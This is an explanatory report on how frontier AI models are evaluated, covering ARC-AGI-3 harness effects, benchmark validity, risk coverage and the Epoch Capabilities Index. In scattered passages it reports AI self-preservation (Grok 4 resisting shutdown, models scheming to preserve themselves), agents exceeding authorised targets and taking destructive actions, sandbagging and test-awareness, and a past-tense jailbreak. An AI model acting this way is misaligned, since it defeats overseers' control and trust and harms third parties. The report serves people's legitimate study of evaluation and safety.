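# Evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models across domains

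## What an evaluation measures and what a full picture would require

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and a single model may help one person debug software and another make sense of a medical symptom. The companies test their models, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds puzzle tests for AI. An evaluation is a planned test with a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a way of scoring the result.

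Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that drew on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some developers have also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards, and they need evaluations to tell whether a model has reached one.

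Testing is easier when a product has a specification. Someone checking a payroll program knows what it should print for a given salary and tax code, and can work through the cases. A frontier model has no complete specification. Its developers train it on an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and find out afterwards what it has learned to do. Some developers publish documents describing how a model should behave, but nobody can list everything it can do or everything people will try with it. Testers therefore have to choose which uses to test, and every evaluation covers only a sample of them.

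### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. ARC-AGI-3 is a convenient example because its designers explained nearly every choice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. The tasks are 135 small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

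The harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Here it gives the model each grid as text, sends the model's moves back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, for instance through better instructions, useful tools or more computing time. ARC Prize deliberately kept elicitation low. In its prompt, it tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, and it provides no tools or advice on strategy.

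Many benchmarks score a model against a set of correct answers or automatic checks. ARC-AGI-3 instead compares the number of actions a model takes to finish each level with a human baseline. The score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the model's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Credit for using fewer actions than the baseline is capped. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count more than early ones. A total of 60% therefore does not mean that the model won 60% of the games.

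A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and it depends on who took part and what the testers counted. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of its games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official play logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human score, but its estimate is compatible with ARC Prize's figure, which reflects whether anybody can solve a game rather than how well a typical person plays.

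The remaining step is to get from the score to a claim about the model. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. A count of moves in grid games is evidence of this only if skill at such games correlates with the ability to learn other unfamiliar things, and the scores alone cannot establish that correlation.

### What can go wrong between score and claim

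Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that people take it to measure. Multiple-choice questions often weaken it, because a model can sometimes find the right option by a shortcut without being able to solve the problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how benchmark designers dealt with construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a partial check, borrowed from the social sciences. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

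Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of its earlier puzzle sets, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it. This is strong evidence that the training data included a lot of similar material, though it does not prove that the model had seen the private test items. Another problem is saturation, which occurs when top models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions, so it is of little use for ranking them.

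A test can also measure a model's capability but not its propensity, or the reverse. A capability is what a model can do when it is properly equipped and tries. A propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra may still be able to go beyond its target. The result shows only that it did not do so in the situations OpenAI thought to construct. Measurements of propensity also have a weakness that exam scores do not, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, and may behave differently in each.

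Coverage is the share of relevant uses, domains or risks that a set of evaluations tests. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test made only of the American questions could be sound and still give a badly wrong impression of how well the models serve Ethiopian users.

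### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores came from the same 55 games, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, a model keeps the notes it writes in its replies but loses the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI complained about this in July, when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The Standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the private reasoning available from one request to the next and replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.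 ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The right-hand column is close to saturation, and ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so we can't conclude that "high" beats "max". The dip at low effort in the left-hand column may also be chance.

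Astra's 62.7% can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8% because both models used the Standard harness, and the gain is very large. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. The 62.7% does not show Astra's upper limit, or how it performs in products where the memory features are switched on.

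The 99.9% score shows that Astra, together with OpenAI's context management, can learn these unfamiliar games almost without fail. It also learns them quickly, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels at maximum effort. But the score can't be used to rank Astra against models that ran in the Standard harness. According to TNW, the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so near-perfect play may not be unique to Astra. The score also doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize declined to make that claim and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

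ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test conditions should take priority. In the earlier dispute over Sol, The Decoder reported ARC Prize's view that one standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning puts them at a disadvantage. ARC Prize has a reasonable case when the aim is to rank models, though an identical interface is not quite neutral if some models depend more than others on what it removes. OpenAI's argument is stronger for judging what a released system could do, including what harm it could do.

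### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that completes a task can do it, at least with that harness and if the answer was not in its training data. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. For example, OpenAI's two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model.

In an earlier experiment by ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand, so the zero was clearly not a limit of the model. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. That could be a real limit, or a different harness might have overcome it. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that a high score with a hand-built harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it. This is a good reason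 to keep such scores off a leaderboard of general intelligence, but less of a reason to ignore them when assessing risk, because people who want to misuse a model can build harnesses too.

The asymmetry is a problem for safety, where the reassuring conclusion is usually that a model *cannot* do something. Bengio and colleagues say this is difficult to prove with high confidence because results depend so heavily on the test examples and the prompt. They add that some models in experiments have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities. It found that in late 2024, the best outside software built around a model raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over a minimal set-up.

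### Four kinds of evidence

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has two private sets, in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, and can test every new model on them. These sets test only knowledge and reasoning. Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model has to act over many steps in a simulated environment. In one of the institute's tasks, models had to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the right order. Questions about plasmids could easily miss this weakness. Agent tasks also cost more. Each of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

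Human trials, unlike either of these kinds, involve users. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such a trial needs participants, a comparison group and time, and even this one assessed only written protocols.

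Records of real use are the most realistic evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. But these records exist only after people start using a model, and by then harm may already have happened. They are also a poor guide to rare misuse, because they don't show dangerous abilities that nobody has exploited yet.

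### Why tests before release miss new uses

Bengio and colleagues call the distance between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". Part of it comes from benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, and part from differences between test conditions and ordinary use. A third part, which better test design can do least about, arises because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to foresee every way it might fail. For example, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study, models further trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A tester could not have predicted this from the original models' scores.

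A full picture would require a valid test, with strong elicitation, for every relevant use and risk. The tests would have to cover propensities as well as capabilities, and evaluators would have to repeat them whenever the model, its harness or its users changed. Nobody has such a picture, and there is not even a widely accepted list of capabilities to measure progress against. The cases that follow examine how far current practice falls short, including in coverage and in keeping up with change. Most uses and many risks may have no test at all. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to near saturation in under six months, and new software around an old model can make earlier results obsolete.

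The remaining difficulty is the quality of specialised test material. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Models now score well above 38% in biology. On a test this hard, an error in the answer key can easily be mistaken for a difficult question, and few people are qualified to tell the difference.

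## How much of the list of risks public benchmarks cover

Measuring coverage requires a list of what ought to be tested. The European Union has published one that developers have legal reasons to take seriously. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks according to the items on that list. It found no questions about several of the abilities that most worry safety researchers.

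### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that can spread widely and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not specify which tests count as evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose whether to sign, supplies some of the missing detail. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not prove compliance.

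Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. The Code also lists model capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and propensities, such as lawlessness or discriminatory bias, that could lead to systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* works with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities.

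These 22 entries are possible sources of risk, and many are harmless in themselves. Long-horizon planning, for instance, is useful in ordinary work. Under the Code, signatories should consider such sources when they work out which systemic risks a model poses, but they do not need a separate benchmark for each one.

### How *Bench-2-CoP* sorted the questions

Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers often cite in reports on their models. MMLU and CommonsenseQA test knowledge and everyday reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 kinds of task that earlier models did poorly on, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions written by experts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. BBQ uses ambiguous situations to test whether a model relies on stereotypes.

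Sorting this many questions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used an AI model. Experts first labelled each of 597 questions with every capability and propensity it tested. The sample was roughly proportional to the sizes of the benchmarks, with at least 30 questions from each. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts' and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched most closely. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

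Those are good figures for the common labels, but they are weak evidence about the rare ones. In the full set, Gemini labelled 5 questions as being about autonomy and none as being about evading oversight. A sample of 597 would probably contain no questions of either kind, so the check could not show whether Gemini would label one correctly. The zeros for evading oversight are still believable, because all six benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, and a model would have to evade oversight through its actions.

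The main results were as follows.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
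| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

Collusion and conflict with other AI systems, two of the propensities, also had no questions.

For the right-hand column, the researchers calculated each benchmark's share separately and averaged the six, so that MMLU, which is much larger than the others, doesn't dominate the result. The paper's summary describes 61.6% and 31.2% as shares of "regulatory-relevant" questions, but dividing the paper's counts for each benchmark by all the questions in that benchmark reproduces both figures. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

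### What the labels count

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Gemini labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, largely because it counted a wrong answer to any factual question as one. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. They also point out that most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent ask about ethical theories, as a philosophy exam would.

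The result for Humanity's Last Exam looks worse, because Gemini labelled 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The questions are academic, many of them in mathematics, and it is hard to see how three quarters of them could reveal such a tendency. Gemini also labelled 1,852 questions as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of reliability, which suggests that it mostly applied the three labels together. Prandi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the exam's designers were looking ahead, but a labelling error seems more likely.

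*Bench-2-CoP* analysed 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the MMLU test has only 14,042. The public download also includes 1,531 validation questions, 285 worked examples and 99,842 auxiliary training questions taken from other datasets, bringing the total to exactly 115,700. So about half of all the questions *Bench-2-CoP* analysed appear to be training material, which nobody uses to score models. Removing it might change the share for hallucination a good deal, but any share that is zero would stay zero.

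Prandi and colleagues then combined the entries to estimate how much of the material bears on each of the four main risks. They put harmful manipulation at 88.2%, CBRN at 1.7%, cyberattacks at 0.8% and loss of control at 0.4%. The Code has no formula for linking sources of risk to these four risks, so they devised one, which counts hallucination and bias as relevant to manipulation. As a result, a wrong answer in a history quiz counts as evidence about a model's ability to manipulate whole populations. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are labelled as manipulation, persuasion or deception. The 88.2% is therefore not a useful estimate, and manipulation looks poorly covered, like the other three risks.

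### Why the number of questions says little

RepliBench is a public benchmark of 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers, for example by obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and setting up computing power to run on. If Prandi and colleagues had included it, self-replication would have risen from 0% of the questions to 0.04%, which would still look negligible even though the collection would contain a dedicated test. Another 50,000 questions in the style of BBQ would increase the total without testing any new risk. Agent tasks also cost more than exam questions, so the number of questions about a risk partly reflects how expensive it is to test.

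Counting how many risks on the list have benchmark questions is a better measure of coverage. Of the 22 risks, 17 (77%) have at least one question, and 12 (55%) have at least 100. But both percentages count mislabeled questions as if their labels were correct, and both give hallucination and CBRN weapons equal weight.

RepliBench was already public when Prandi and colleagues wrote that there are "no established methods or early warning systems" for detecting capabilities such as self-replication. They also left out coding benchmarks, which developers routinely cite and which are somewhat relevant to autonomy and tool use. They do say that they never meant to deny that other safety benchmarks exist. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't show it has assessed systemic risks by reporting scores on these six benchmarks.

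### Benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers much of what *Bench-2-CoP* left out. The researchers found 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test the safety of agents, meaning models that can use tools and act over many steps. One author read all the papers and recorded which of ten risks each benchmark was designed to test and which it only touched on. Three AI models then flagged doubtful entries for review. No second person coded the papers independently, so the counts depend heavily on one reader's judgement.

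| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly test it |
|---|---|
| Harm from several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Damage to the physical or wider environment | 3 |
| Lack of robustness | 0 |

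The six benchmarks on autonomy, including RepliBench, fill some of the gaps identified in *Bench-2-CoP*. Another of the six, AgentMisalignment, tests whether models avoid oversight and resist being shut down. A third ran more than 100,000 shutdown trials on 13 models, in which xAI's Grok 4 resisted 97% of the time. Several of the multi-agent benchmarks test collusion. Automated AI research is not among the ten risks, though METR, an independent testing group, measures related abilities.

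A benchmark can still cover a risk thinly. All six of these benchmarks and 28 of the others run in sandboxes, which are simulated or isolated environments where the model can do no real damage. In one of the six, which tests whether models scheme to preserve themselves, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Neither figure necessarily applies to a product with different tools. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety but not usefulness, so a model that refused every request could get an excellent score on them.

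Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them similarly. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, which could explain the low agreement without any of them being faulty. For example, a model may refuse a criminal's request and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email. Four benchmarks are too few to settle much, but the result gives no reason to assume that a model that scores well on one risk would also do well on another that hasn't been tested.

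The zero for robustness means that no benchmark is mainly designed to test it, for instance by checking whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rephrases a request. Seven touch on robustness while testing something else.

### When the same question is asked differently

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, directly tested the effect of rephrasing. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the Code's four main risks. Their set is less than a hundredth the size of the one in *Bench-2-CoP*, but it includes tests chosen for each risk. They gave 18 models the original items, then reworded versions, then versions set in an invented workplace with background documents.

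Rewording the items hardly changed the average scores, but placing them in a workplace setting often did. On a scale where higher is safer, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72 on the original items to 52 on the workplace versions, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86 to 91. A test that used only the original items would have shown a gap of 14 points between the two models instead of 39.

When Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst response across the altered versions of each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several results is lower than their average. The rewriting also changed what some items tested. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The worst-case scores probably exaggerate how fragile the models are, though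 testing only one wording clearly misses some failures.

The researchers also asked 21 people to explore their public dashboard of results. Twenty said they understood what the scores represented, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Known risks and unknown ones

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and classifies them by how much their designers already knew about the risks. Of these, 170 test a familiar risk with fixed material, such as a set of prompts known to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of a familiar risk, for example by generating fresh attacks automatically. Five cover problems that researchers have documented but seldom treat as safety issues, such as the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. Only two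 look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The boundaries between these groups are a matter of judgement, but a few misplaced benchmarks could not explain such a large imbalance.

The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks mainly report pass and failure rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Without that distinction, a 5% failure rate could mean that a model was occasionally rude or that it sometimes explained how to build a weapon.

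Nor does a failure rate show how often people will meet the failure. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for this:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The paper applies its formula to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of requests in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.0005 gives an estimate that about one in 90,000 of all requests would be about self-harm and not refused. For sexual content, the model refused 84.8% of test requests, and the subject made up 5.93% of real ones, which gives about one in 110. These estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, though the two refusal rates look fairly similar. The paper's own table gives a lower figure for sexual content and a higher one for violence, but neither follows from its formula.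 The estimates measure exposure and don't measure how much harm each reply would do.

### Tests outside the public benchmarks

Governments and companies run many tests that none of these counts include. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, the strength of models' safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence. These topics include all four of the Code's main risks in some form. The institute also tests self-replication, for which its researchers built RepliBench. It pays much less attention to hallucination and bias, which make up most of the material in *Bench-2-CoP*. Popular benchmarks alone therefore give a lopsided impression of what evaluators test.

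Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that this work is not part of a standard public record. This is a fair complaint about accountability, since outsiders can't judge a test they can't see. However, it does not show that the risks have gone untested.

Comparing what companies disclose is one way to learn more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, does this in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition uses evidence collected up to 3 June and, according to Emmerson and colleagues, assesses companies' safety practices and governance. This information differs from a model's test results, because a company can have thorough procedures and still have a model that does badly.

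An earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covered what eight developers reported about elicitation in their tests for dangerous abilities. It compared these reports with the Code's requirement that elicitation match what likely misusers could manage. For example, developers could allow a model more computing time in cyber tests or several attempts at a CBRN question. These comparisons rely only on what companies publish, so they don't show whether a company skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

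### Risks that nobody has named

The choice of which risks to list is partly political. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), there was considerable tension during the Code's negotiation over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. The final Code's main categories barely mention fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation. A company could test thoroughly for all four main risks and still learn little about whether its model treats job applicants fairly.

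*Bench-2-CoP* needed a fixed list of risks to calculate percentages, but the law firm BCLP describes the Code's appendix as non-exhaustive. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, considering serious incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring a model after release.

Agents can lose safety instructions during long tasks, a problem that emerged recently. The software that runs them often replaces the older part of the record with a summary, as OpenAI's context management does, and the summary may leave out a user's early instruction to ask before deleting anything. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions and resisted being shut down, but none of their 40 benchmarks tests for the problem. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether OpenAI's summaries ever drop a safety instruction.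 Few people would have listed this risk before agents began working long enough to need summaries.

Discoveries like this reduce coverage even when the tests stay the same. If researchers identified ten more sources of risk that nobody had tested for, the 17 entries that *Bench-2-CoP* found some questions for would go from 77% of the list to 53%. Since nobody knows how many risks remain unidentified, no percentage of this kind can measure how much of the total danger evaluators have examined.

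Open-ended testing can add to the list of risks. In the two exceptions that Yu and colleagues found, researchers had language models write new evaluations or had several models interact. Such work has found herding among groups of models and cases where larger models behave worse than smaller ones. Once someone has described such a behaviour, a benchmark designer can write a fixed test for it, but open-ended testing covers only the situations that the researchers or their models create.

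## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks combined into one score

Even a benchmark that covers an important ability well can have a short useful life. Benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and designers then replace them with harder ones whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. If one model was tested on MMLU in 2023 and another on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, we can't tell from their scores how much better the newer model is.

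Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so readers can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. The index uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded that paper, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

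### From scores to ability

The method is a form of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

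ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but over a narrower range. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this tradeoff for a designer writing 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test will be very sensitive near that level and useless elsewhere. Varying their difficulty widely makes the test work for many more models, but its results will be noisier because there are few questions at each level.

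Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, with difficulties of 145 and 165 and a slope of 0.2 each. The formula gives these scores:

| Model's ability | Score on Easy | Score on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 140 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 73% | 5% |
| 160 | 95% | 27% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |

Going from 150 to 160 adds 22 percentage points on Easy, but going from 160 to 170 adds only 4. Progress would seem to have nearly stopped on Easy alone, but to be speeding up on Hard. The two gains in ability are equal in that each multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4 on both benchmarks.

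Small errors also matter much more near the ceiling. A model with an ability of 170 should score 99.3% on Easy. If mistakes in the answer key lowered its score by one percentage point, that score alone would imply an ability of about 165. Epoch has had to correct mistakes like these in FrontierMath, its own set of very hard maths problems. To partly protect against this, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

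### Linking benchmarks that share models

To place Easy and Hard on the same scale, Epoch needs models that have taken both. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, where *p* is the score:

*C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*

If a model scores 73% on Easy, its ability is 5 points above Easy's difficulty. If it also scores 5% on Hard, its ability is about 15 points below Hard's, so Hard is about 20 points harder than Easy. Epoch can then compare a model that took only Easy with one that took only Hard.

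In reality the slopes are also unknown and every score is noisy, so Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, maker or computing power. To get more overlap with early models, Epoch added older benchmarks, with scores taken from developers' own reports.

Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It needs these fixed points because the benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The two fixed models have no margin of error by definition, and the intervals for other models show how uncertain their positions are relative to those two.

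### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026 to trace the models that had the highest score when they came out. These are some of them:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
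| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The rise since GPT-4 is far too large for the margins of error to explain. The order of the leading models is much less certain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart, with intervals about six points wide. Two models from July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, are within a point and a half of Fable 5. News coverage still tends to focus on the order. In June, for example, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had "dethroned" GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160.

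Both scores had risen by more than a point by September, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results for one model can slightly change other models' scores. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition. On 4 November 2026, Epoch announced a change of method (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The old method found the single set of values that best fit the observed scores, then repeated the calculation on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. The new Bayesian method calculates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope at once. The figures in the table predate the change, so scores from before and after November should not go on the same graph.

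Epoch's main finding is that top scores have risen faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than among other models. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models also starts about 5 points higher, so they brought an initial jump in scores.

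The comparison divides models roughly, counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and it uses only 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others. Still, when extended to 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the new trend gave about 165, with a 90% range of 162 to 171 for the next record. Epoch later scored Astra at 167, which is within that range, though this is only one test.

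### Whether the points are evenly spaced

The claim that progress has sped up assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* questions whether measures like this have meaningful units. It compares them with temperature, where the step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C. These equal steps make it possible to talk about rates of warming, even though 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

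An ECI of 160 is likewise not twice an ECI of 80, and Epoch doesn't claim that it is. The more serious problem is that benchmark data can't establish equal steps either. If we replace each ability *C* with *A* = e^*C* and each difficulty *D* with *B* = e^*D*, the formula becomes:

expected score = *A*^*α* / (*A*^*α* + *B*^*α*)

This version predicts exactly the same scores, but steady growth in *C* becomes exponential growth in *A*. The data can't show which version is right. The acceleration would still appear after this change, since the growth rate would still more than double, but spacing the scale differently could remove it.

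Epoch acknowledges part of this, warning that other things people care about may not rise in line with ECI points. A gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people, when Epoch launched the index. If that relation still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. Progress could therefore look like a straight line on a graph of ECI scores and an exponential curve on a graph of time horizons, and neither graph would show how much more useful or dangerous the models had become.

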